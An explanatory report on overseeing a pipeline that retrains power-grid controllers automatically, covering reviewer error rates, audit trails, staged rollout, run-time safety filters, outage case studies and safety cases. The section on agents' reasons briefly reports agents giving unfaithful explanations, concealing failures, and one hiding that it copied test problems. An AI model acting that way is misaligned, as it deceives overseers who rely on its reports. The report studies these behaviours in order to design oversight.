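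Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Some of this evidence is solid, such as research on automation bias, but some is tentative, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI. They mention that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

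The person they have in mind approves an agent's steps all day, whereas Estmark's engineer reviews one candidate a week, so she should suffer less from constant requests. Loss of skill could affect her just as badly. If software made the choices at all four control points for two years, nobody at Estmark would have selected training data or set up the simulator by hand in that time, and new recruits would never have done either. The feedback problem is easier to avoid, because Estmark can keep its reviewers' decisions out of anything that trains or instructs the retraining agent.

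### Planted faults, second reviewers and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known faults to find out whether reviewers catch them, as does Stein. At Estmark, someone outside the review team could slip a faulty candidate into the queue once a month. One might be trained in a simulator with last year's solar capacity, and another on data without storms. The separate release program would keep each faulty file's fingerprint on a blocklist, so a careless approval could not put it into service.

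This would give Estmark its own rough estimate of q. If reviewers caught 4 of 12 planted faults in a year, the estimate would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 65%. An operator with 40 controllers could plant 480 faults a year and estimate q to within about 4 percentage points. Reviewers would also see a bad candidate every month instead of every two years. Estmark should count wrongly refused candidates as well, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

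Neither paper reports a trial of planted faults in safety review. The nearest support comes from aviation. According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than warning them that failures can happen, but does not eliminate it. The evidence for ordinary training is weaker. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 journal reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, although the estimate was imprecise.

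Two reviewers who each catch 30% of harmful candidates would together catch 51% (1 − 0.7²) if their misses were unrelated. But in an experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed that another had checked. He also cites evidence that people make fewer such errors when they feel personally accountable, and that merely following a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Estmark's two reviewers should therefore work separately, write down a first judgement before reading the agent's report, and each sign for their own conclusion. Since this doubles the reviewing work, it makes sense only for the choices that could do the most harm.

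Software can also act as a second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. He did not count false alarms, which could make such a system exhausting to use. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. That is worrying for Estmark, because a missing storm or a battery absent from the simulator is also an omission.

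Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected because they can make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. If each reviewer independently caught 30% of faults, nine would together catch 96%, while two would catch 51%.

Having one reviewer check more can help more than getting another opinion. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, and the researcher limited how many figures it could look up at the source. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The errors were simple, and the researcher tested each limit on only 25 faulty drafts. Still, the reviewer found the error whenever it looked up the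 right line. That is a good reason to give Estmark's reviewers the connection register and the raw records, not just a summary.

Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills that review depends on. Every three months, Estmark's engineers could choose the training data, configure the simulator and judge a candidate by hand, then compare their choices with the pipeline's. The argument for this practice is based on the general finding that unused skills fade. Neither Stein nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial showing that such exercises keep reviewers good at catching errors, but the exercises would at least show whether anyone at Estmark could still do the work by hand.

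### What the audit trail must hold

Unlike the reviewer, an auditor can see how the controller behaved on the real grid, compare months of choices and look for patterns. But she can do this only if the pipeline kept an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct each choice, the evidence for it and its result. Estmark's audit trail would need at least the following.

| Item | What to keep | What an auditor can find out |
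|---|---|---|
| Data versions | An exact copy of the training data, its fingerprint, and every discarded reading with the reason | Whether the pipeline dropped a storm or kept a broken sensor |
| Simulator configuration | The full settings, the software version, and the connection register as it stood that day | Whether the simulator matched the records available at the time |
| Random seeds | The starting number for every random process in training and testing | Whether a good result depended on a lucky draw |
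| Rejected alternatives | Every other candidate, data selection and setting that the pipeline tried, with its score | How many attempts came before the pass |
| Test results | The result for each test day, the pass marks in force, and the tested controller file | Whether the candidate really passed, by running the test again |
| Identity of the deciding software | The exact version of each program; for a language model, also its instructions, settings, inputs and outputs | Whether choices changed when the software did |

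Rejected alternatives are the easiest to leave out, because nobody needs them to run the grid. Which software was used matters because AutoRL's agents looked for different faults when the researchers changed the underlying model.

The trail should also name the people involved, including whoever approved the retraining specification and any staff who reversed the controller's actions. Estmark should store the trail where the retraining agent can add entries but not change them. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, the fingerprints will no longer match after an edit or deletion. The release program should reject any candidate with an incomplete trail, since AutoRL's coordinating agent once went ahead despite missing records.

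### Why the same recipe can produce a different controller

An auditor who checks a controller by training it again from the recorded data and settings will often get a different controller. Training starts from random weights, the controller tries random actions, and practice scenarios are drawn in random order. Computers generate these random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so using the same seed repeats the same draws, but other sources of difference remain.

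Computers also round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split a sum into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Several copies of the simulator may also run in parallel and return results in whatever order they finish. A new processor or an updated software library can also change the results.

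Such differences stay tiny in many kinds of computing, but reinforcement learning can amplify them. Suppose two switching actions have almost equal scores. A rounding difference can change which one is chosen. The simulated grid then moves to a different state, and the two runs learn from different experience. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ doubled every 1,000 training updates, it would grow to about 1 after 53,000 updates. The final controllers might perform equally well overall but still choose different actions during a storm.

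This is one reason researchers report averages. Marzari and colleagues trained each method 50 times to compare controllers on a small grid with six substations. Estmark could force its software to add numbers in a fixed order on identical machines, which can make runs repeatable but usually slows them down. It can't make a retraining agent repeatable this way if the agent uses a vendor's language model, because the model normally picks its words partly at random and the vendor may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the audit.

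Estmark therefore has to keep the controller file as well as the training recipe. Repeating the 400-day test on the stored file takes about 20 minutes and should give nearly the same result. Retraining with new seeds tests whether the original result was typical. If it was, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 reruns. At six hours each, those reruns would take 114 hours on one machine, so they are worth doing only when something looks suspicious. A pipeline that openly kept the best of five runs would also tend to produce an unusually good result, and the auditor can recognise this only if the audit trail includes the other four.

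### Do an agent's reasons explain its choices?

Unlike an optimiser, a retraining agent also leaves an account of its reasoning in ordinary language. Suppose it writes, "I discarded 3 to 5 February because sensor 14 was stuck." An auditor would like this to be faithful, meaning that the stuck sensor really did cause the choice. A weaker property, monitorability, would also be useful. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader has a good chance of spotting a problem, even if it leaves out part of what drove the choice.

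There are good grounds to doubt that agents' explanations are faithful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They suggest comparing an agent's summary with its raw log. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have run a test, but not one that discarded the three days to raise its score and then gave a stuck sensor as the reason, if the sensor really was stuck.

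The evidence on whether people can spot problems by reading an agent's records is more encouraging. In most of the BAITBENCH runs that relied on a shortcut, the agent left written signs of it that would have given a reader plenty of warning. But one agent in PostTrainBench made its copying of test problems harder to detect. So although an admission in the record is strong evidence of a problem, the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence would be weaker still if developers rewarded agents for reasoning that looked acceptable.

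An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. She could replace sensor 14's readings for those three days with normal ones, leave everything else alone, and ask the agent to choose again. The agent's answers vary, so she would have to repeat each case, perhaps 20 times. If the agent discarded the days in 18 of 20 runs with the stuck sensor and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the sensor was probably a real cause. If it still discarded them in 17 of the 20 corrected runs, something else was driving the choice. This test works only while the same version of the model is available, and it tests one reason at a time.

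For most audits, whether the choice was right matters more than why the agent made it. The auditor can look at the sensor's readings and the maintenance log herself.

### How many choices to audit

With four control points and weekly retraining, Estmark's pipeline makes 208 main choices a year. At an average of four hours each, checking them all would take as long as the full weekly review. Auditing a random 50 would take about 200 hours. If b of the 208 choices are bad, the chance that a random audit of n choices includes at least one of them is

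1 − C(208 − b, n) / C(208, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n items from N. For two bad choices and 50 audits, this comes to

1 − (158 × 157) / (208 × 207) ≈ 42%.

So the audit would miss both bad choices more often than not. Estmark would have to audit 162 choices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad choice she examines. If she recognised only one in three, as the journal reviewers did with planted errors, the audit's chance of finding at least one would fall from 42% to about 15%.

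Random audits are much better at finding faults that persist. An outdated solar figure left in the simulator for ten weeks would lead to ten bad choices, and an audit of 50 choices would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The audits should be spread over the year, about one a week, because an audit in December can't do much about a simulator error from January that has already affected dozens of controllers.

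Random sampling is poorly suited to catching bad choices that can do serious damage even if made only once. Estmark should therefore audit every choice in a short list of high-stakes categories, where possible before the candidate enters service. The list might include any simulator change other than a figure copied from the register, any decision to discard data from an outage or alarm, and the first release after new equipment arrives.

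Suppose 20 of the 208 choices fall into these categories. Estmark could audit all 20 and a random 30 of the other 188, for the same total of 50. If either of the two bad choices was high-stakes, the auditor would certainly examine it. If both were among the ordinary choices, her chance of examining at least one would fall from 42% to 29%, which is acceptable if those choices can do little harm.

The people who write the specification should define the categories, and a separate program should apply them, because an agent that labelled its own choices could call a risky one routine. The random sample of ordinary choices can also reveal high-stakes choices that the categories do not cover. Estmark should draw that sample only after the agent has made its choices, so that neither the agent nor the engineers who run the pipeline can know which ones an auditor will review.

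## Can a bad update be contained after release?

Reviewers will miss some bad updates, and an audit may come weeks too late. The damage from a missed fault then depends on how much of the grid the new controller affects and on what safeguards lie between its decisions and the equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of testing before release can guarantee that a learned controller will meet only the conditions its developers expected. Operators therefore release new versions in stages and add run-time protection, meaning separate mechanisms that block, correct or replace the controller's actions during operation.

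### Releasing in stages

Estmark's specification begins with shadow running. From 06:00 to 14:00 on Monday, the candidate receives live measurements and logs what it would do, while the current controller runs the grid. The log shows whether the candidate loads properly, answers in time and proposes only permitted actions, and how often it disagrees with the current controller. But eight hours contain only 96 five-minute steps. If the controller has to act in 200 of a week's 2,016 steps, the shadow run can be expected to include about ten of them, or none if congestion comes in the evening.

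Shadow running can't show what the candidate's actions would have caused. Suppose the candidate proposes splitting a substation at 10:00 and the current controller does nothing. At 10:05 the candidate receives measurements from the unsplit grid. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with a small local network in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They had to simulate the next time step to score a controller's proposals while a different controller was in charge.

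At 14:00 the candidate takes over in the northern region. Its actions now have real effects, so engineers can compare measured flows with predicted ones and see how often control-room staff reverse a switching action. During the trial, a faulty controller can operate only the northern switches, but it can still cause harm further south because switching in the north changes flows there too.

Wider release can reveal conflicts that appear only when two regions both run the new version, such as both controllers pushing power onto the same line. By then, Estmark would have no region still running the old version to compare against.

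Short trials are poor at finding faults that need unusual stress. If a fault shows only on 5 random days a year, the chance that a trial of n days includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 5/365)ⁿ.

A two-week trial therefore has about an 18% chance of catching the fault, and a 95% chance would take about 217 days. Stressful days also tend to cluster. If all five fall in one cold spell, a two-week trial at a random time of year has only a 5% chance of overlapping it, and a trial in June has none. Running the trial in ten separate regions would raise the chance from 18% to roughly 85% if stressful days occurred independently in each region, but a cold spell would probably reach all ten at once.

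A two-week trial also takes longer than Estmark's weekly retraining cycle, so the pipeline produces two more candidates by the time the northern region has finished testing one. Estmark could retrain less often, or it could keep replacing the version on trial and treat the results as evidence about the whole series. The second option works for a fault in the training recipe, which every version would share, but not for a fault from one unlucky training run.

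### Going back to the old version

Restoring the previous controller, which engineers call rollback, should take minutes. Estmark has to stop the pipeline first, or the next scheduled release may reintroduce the fault. It also has to check that the old version can still read its inputs, since an update that added battery measurements might have changed the input order.

After a rollback, the old controller takes over a grid that the new one has rearranged, possibly into a layout the old one seldom met in training. Estmark's rule that at most 2 substations may be away from their normal layout helps because staff can return them to normal one at a time and check the flows after each step. Rollback needs a trigger, so the official guidance of December 2025 recommends that operators set thresholds in advance for falling back.

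### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time protection acts sooner. One well-established form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers proposed in the 1990s for upgrading control software on a running system. It has a learned controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. At every time step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the decision module checks whether the baseline could still keep the plant safe after that action. If not, the baseline takes over at once.

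Damare and colleagues based this decision on a barrier certificate, a function h(x) of the plant's state x. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the baseline controller can always keep it from becoming negative if it starts out positive. For a proposed action u, the module estimates h one step ahead, written ĥ(x, u), and subtracts λ(u), the largest error the estimate could contain. The baseline takes over if

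ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,

or if the plant is so near the edge of its normal operating range that it could leave that range within one step.

One study tested an automatic switch to a baseline controller in a detailed simulation of a microgrid, where a controller trained with reinforcement learning had to keep a solar installation's voltage within 3% of its target. The test used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the baseline took over after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. At 3.2 milliseconds per step, that left a margin of about 9 milliseconds. A search for states that would cause the learned controllers to fail found 19 among 300,000 starting points. All 19 led to a violation when the learned controller ran alone, and none did with the baseline in reserve.

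These results depend on an accurate model of the plant. The equations behind the certificate matched the simulated voltage to within about 0.1% on average, and the method did not yet allow for noise. Estmark's model could easily be less accurate, and proving anything about a large grid with thousands of layouts is much harder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the baseline, though its cases were groups of robots and aircraft. A cautious proof also restricts the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that the controller's freedom is limited to the region in which engineers can certify the backup.

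The baseline also needs enough time to act. Paying generators takes minutes to have an effect, so Estmark's decision module would have to hand over control while the line could still carry its load for that long.

In the original arrangement, the baseline stayed in control once it had taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrained the learned controller while the baseline was in control, then let it return. Damare and colleagues also tried this. When the baseline stayed in control for longer, the retrained controllers no longer failed in any of the states where the originals had failed. However, they had been retrained on those same states, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would perform in others. For Estmark, such retraining would also create a new, untested version in the middle of an emergency.

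The module that decides when to override a retrained controller must not depend on anything the retraining changes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that hands control to a conventional optimiser when a group of learned estimates disagree too much about the proposed action. This is a sensible way to detect unfamiliar conditions, but the estimates come from the same training as the controller. Each retraining therefore changes both the controller and the check on it, and a bad training set could make the estimates agree on a wrong answer.

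### Filters and relays

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and corrects single actions. For a setting that can vary smoothly, such as an inverter's output, it typically picks the action u closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where h is the remaining safety margin and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

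The guarantee weakens when engineers build the filter for a real grid. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, start from an ideal filter that would keep grid frequency within its limits after a sudden loss of generation. That filter would need central computing and a full model, which they call impractical. Their working version runs at each inverter using local measurements, and they calculate how far it might let the frequency stray past the limit. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) also lists open questions, including whether such filters always have a permissible action when equipment is short of energy and whether the grid stays stable when many filters interact.

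Switching actions are all-or-nothing, so a filter for Estmark would simulate each one and reject any that would overload a line. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests such a filter in Grid2Op. In 20 runs on a small grid, Malik forced a line out of service and measured how many steps the controller survived, up to 200. The two-level controller in the table chooses broad goals from a short list of safe switching actions.

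| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival, but peak loading still reached 1.14, well above the filter's own threshold of 0.98. A likely reason is that the filter replaced blocked actions with doing nothing, which can leave a line overloaded after an outage. Because a filter can only block harmful actions, the controller still has to supply good ones. Malik describes safety as independent of the learned controller's quality, yet his results changed greatly when he put a better controller behind the filter.

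On a grid with 118 buses, the unfiltered controller also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 0.88, so there was little for the filter to improve. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains a drafting note about missing charts. Its filter predicted flows with the simulator's own model, whereas a real operator would have to build one. Su and colleagues warn that limits that hold in theory may fail in operation because simulation models differ from the real system.

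If Estmark's filter used the training simulator, one mistake in it could undermine training, testing and protection at once. For example, if repair work lowered a line's true limit from 500 to 460 megawatts and nobody updated the records, the filter would allow 98% of 500, or 490 megawatts, which is 6.5% above the true limit. Estmark should give the filter its own grid model and line limits, have different engineers maintain them, and prevent the retraining pipeline from changing either. BCOOLER had this kind of separation because the building's own management system checked its actions.

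If the other safeguards fail, protective relays still disconnect a line when current or voltage passes a fixed setting. They need no model of the controller and work however badly it behaves. But they are designed to protect equipment and don't guarantee that customers keep their power. Their settings are also valid only for certain grid layouts, because splitting a substation changes how much current flows during a fault. Engineers therefore have to check the settings against every layout on the permitted list, and the pipeline must have no way to change the settings.

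### Two automatic updates that spread too fast

Two failures in ordinary computing show what happens when an automatic release has weak containment. Neither involved reinforcement learning, and neither involved a plant.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent small files describing new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a file that crashed the Windows computers loading it. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), engineers withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports 8.5 million affected devices.

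CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition that listed 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st position. A file released in July required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist.

CrowdStrike had run a stress test in March, four earlier files had worked, and an automatic validator had passed the new one. But the validator also expected 21 inputs, so it missed the mistake. Nobody had run the new file in the component that would read it. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it treated these files as configuration data, not code, and sent them out without those stages. An operator could likewise treat a controller's weights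 as configuration data, and the North American grid's rules on authorising changes may not cover them.

Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that hadn't yet loaded it but did not restore those that had. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file's release. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of inputs and begun testing every new file. It releases new files to a small group first, then to progressively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step, and customers can choose when and where to accept them.

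The second company, Cloudflare, carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits the model uses. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit of the program that read it, and the program crashed.

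The limit was a kind of check, but the program had no safe response to a file that failed it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that customers began to see errors at 11:28 and that an automatic test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led engineers to suspect an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the software from producing new files, then inserted an old one by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

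Some customers were on an older version of the program, which didn't crash. It gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away real visitors. This failure is closer to what Estmark should fear, because a controller that crashes raises an alarm and hands over to the fallback, whereas one that misreads its inputs keeps switching lines.

On 5 December, another rapid configuration change caused a second outage, which affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for around 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the repairs were complete. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback, and a program that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. Some updates go to non-paying customers first. Cloudflare also found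 that its engineers depended on the company's own network to fix that network, so it built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with over 200 staff.

Estmark could copy most of this, but not the choice of who goes first, because nobody in the northern region agreed to test new controllers in return for free electricity. Containment software can also fail. Cloudflare acknowledged that automating a manual task as part of the same repair programme caused another outage in February 2026. Estmark should test changes to its filter and rollback tools as carefully as it tests a new controller.

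### Does containment make approval unnecessary?

If a safeguard outside the controller works for any controller, it will also work for updated ones, so nobody needs to approve each version. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) argues that a filter that keeps any controller safe would be very useful for devices such as solar inverters, because grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller and manufacturers may refuse to reveal how theirs work. The roadmap treats the design of such filters as an open research problem.

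The argument is strong for sudden, measurable harm if the fallback is ready and independent, but much weaker for damage that builds up without crossing a limit. Suppose a circuit breaker needs an overhaul after 2,000 operations. A controller that operates it twice a day reaches that number in 1,000 days, while one that operates it ten times a day reaches it in 200. Every one of those operations could pass the filter. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, so the filter could even add to the wear. Zhang observes that ageing cables and transformers produce small, cumulative changes that are often hard to tell from noise. Estmark could limit each breaker's daily operations, but only after an engineer had thought of it. A reviewer comparing two controllers might notice the extra switching without any such rule.

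Containment can also fail when many sites need it at once. For example, 40 controllers might each have a 1% chance of handing over to their fallbacks on a stressful day, while the control room can manage only two handovers. If the controllers fail independently, the chance of three or more handovers is below 1%, and the chance of all 40 is practically zero. If they share a fault, there is a 1% chance that all 40 hand over together. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites nuclear plant experience showing that faults shared by identical copies of software are the main concern for simultaneous failures, and that the established defence is to use different designs. An operator could keep some sites on an older version, but that controller may fit the grid less well.

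The drawback of reverting can grow until the older version is no longer a safe fallback. Solar capacity is rising by 60 megawatts a month, so a controller from six months ago was trained for a grid with 360 megawatts less solar. A proof about a baseline controller also goes out of date when new equipment arrives. Estmark can at least track this with little extra work, because comparing each candidate with every earlier version also scores each possible fallback on the current grid.

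The value of approval depends on how often containment fails. With the earlier invented figures, reviewing every candidate pays if a harmful release costs more than about €3.3 million on average. Suppose an uncontained failure costs €100 million and a contained one costs almost nothing. If containment fails 1 time in 20, the average is €5 million and review is worthwhile. If it fails 1 time in 100, the average is €1 million and review costs more than it saves. For Estmark to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100, its protection would have to stop about 300 faulty controllers without a failure. Estmark would have to run nearly all of those trials in a simulator, and they would cover only the kinds of fault its engineers had thought to plant.

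## What a safety case for unattended updates must show

Data checks, hidden test days, filters and rollback each reduce one kind of risk. Anyone deciding whether to let Estmark release controllers without human approval would also want to know how these measures work together and what would happen if one failed. Safety-critical industries usually answer such questions with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A good case for releasing a controller in Estmark's northern region would therefore give little support for releasing the same controller in the south.

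### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, as is common. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this candidate will rarely overload a line". Evidence is anything people can inspect, such as the results from 400 test days. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to include why those 400 days resemble the days the controller will face.

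A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects a component's performance to the safety of the whole system. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found this gap in safety cases for self-driving cars. One template included the sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its camera software correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not connect the two figures, so readers could not tell whether 87% was high enough to keep crashes within the limit.

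Salay and colleagues link perception errors to crashes with a chain of probabilities. They list situations in which a perception error would cause a crash, then set limits on how often each situation arises and how often the error occurs. The steps between the top claim and the lowest claims are purely deductive. Only the lowest claims involve the uncertain part, which is generalising from test results.

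A similar sum for Estmark would be

R = Σ fₕ × aₕ × bₕ,

where R is the number of harmful events a year, fₕ is how often dangerous situation h occurs in a year, aₕ is the chance that the controller takes a harmful action in it, and bₕ is the chance that run-time protection fails to stop that action. Suppose an evening peak with a major line out occurs 20 times a year, the controller acts harmfully in 1 such evening in 200, and the protection misses 1 harmful action in 50. This situation then contributes 0.002 harmful events a year, or one every 500 years. Each of the three numbers needs its own evidence, and the case also needs a reason to believe that the list of situations is complete enough.

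Salay and colleagues meant their structure to stay the same when engineers replace a component. In Estmark's sum, retraining mainly changes *a*. But *b* can change too, because the protection may stop one controller's mistakes better than another's. In Malik's grid experiments, the same kind of filter gave much better results behind a better controller.

### Why a case for one controller lapses

Lee and colleagues say that in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, the safety justification is largely settled from the time engineers validate the system until the next design change or certification cycle. Estmark changes its controller every week, and Lee and colleagues say that such changes invalidate static evidence, which is gathered once about one version.

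Some of the evidence still holds after an update, though. The 400 test results are about one controller file and provide little evidence about next week's file. But proof that the retraining agent has no permission to open the hidden test days is about the pipeline, so it still holds next week. A case for unattended updates therefore has to be about the update process, and its top claim has to cover any candidate the process might release, including ones that don't exist yet. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a similar shift for automated vehicles, where the argument has to support the claim that the product will stay safe over future releases.

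A process can also build up a record, which a controller that serves for one week can't. If Estmark made 26 releases over half a year and none proved harmful, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of releases from this process are harmful. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful would take about 300 harmless releases, or nearly six years. An operator with 40 similar controllers would make 300 releases in eight weeks, but they would all come from one pipeline in one season, so they would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent trials.

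If Estmark's vendor replaces the language model behind the retraining agent, the old record partly describes a different process, so the safety case should treat the new model as a reason to restart the record.

### The York method

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component as engineers develop it. The process has six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If verification shows that the component misses a requirement, engineers return to an earlier stage and may have to reconsider the requirement itself.

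York's researchers wrote the original method for software that learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning by treating the simulator as a source of data and applying the method's four standards for data to it. At Estmark, the standards would mean roughly this:

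- Accuracy: the simulated flows match the flows on the real grid.
- Completeness: the simulator covers the storms, outages and solar output that the controller may meet.
- Relevance: simulated measurements reach the controller in the same form as real ones.
- Balance: training returns to rare but important states often enough.

Engineers produce a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of separate datasets for training and testing. An independent team writes the verification plan to find out when the controller fails, and the developers can't see that plan during development.

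Imrie and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 more that began close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' trials | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
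|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to reconsider all three plans. Estmark's equivalent would be a separate set of tests that start with a line already close to its limit, because such cases are too rare in ordinary weeks to affect an average much.

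Even the passing results are weaker evidence for a safety case than they look. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. And an average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that every mission stayed at or below 20.

The verification team also built a simplified model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used a program to check the requirements against it by formal proof. In the paper's formulas, the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" appear to be swapped, so one formula, read literally, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the reported results make sense. In a live pipeline, a similar error could lead the program to approve the wrong behaviour every week, so a person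 should check each formula on a few cases with known answers.

The method has two limits for Estmark. It assumes a human verification team, and Imrie and colleagues don't explain how an unattended pipeline could work without one. They also leave for future work how to produce evidence for a controller that trains in simulation and then runs in the real world. The heating controller at the ETA Research Factory lost its advantage at that step.

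Their advice on deployment is more immediately useful. The error log has to record sequences of states, because harm may build up over several actions. At Estmark, three switching actions could each look reasonable but together leave the grid one failure away from an overload.

### Finding the evidence that a change has voided

A safety case for a changing grid could contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and somebody has to know which of them a change affects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to automate much of the search for affected evidence. Their example is a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. Moving it to a factory with narrower corridors or a different top speed may invalidate the argument that it is safe.

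Cheng and colleagues first turn each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula that a program can check. For example, the original case might include the claim that false alarms affect only performance. The formula for this claim is that if the front vehicle's camera reports an object that isn't there, and the vehicle behind keeps at least its braking distance, then nothing hits the front vehicle from behind while it stops. They then label each piece of evidence with tags such as "braking distance" or "rear agent". When something changes, a database query finds the evidence with the matching tags, and the program checks whether it still holds.

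Estmark could write its solar check as

|G_sim − G_reg| ≤ 0.01 × G_reg,

where G_sim is the solar capacity in the simulator and G_reg is the capacity in the connection register. When the March solar farm raises the register from 1,950 to 2,010 megawatts, the difference is 60 and the permitted difference is about 20. The formula becomes false, and stays false until the pipeline updates the simulator.

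Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty in updating a safety case. At the easiest level, all the evidence remains valid, and software only has to update a figure in the safety case. At the next level, some evidence has become invalid, but more data or new tests can restore it. The March solar farm is at this level. At the hardest level, the structure of the argument no longer fits, and people may have to change it. Estmark's battery is at this level because the old argument doesn't cover equipment that both draws and supplies power.

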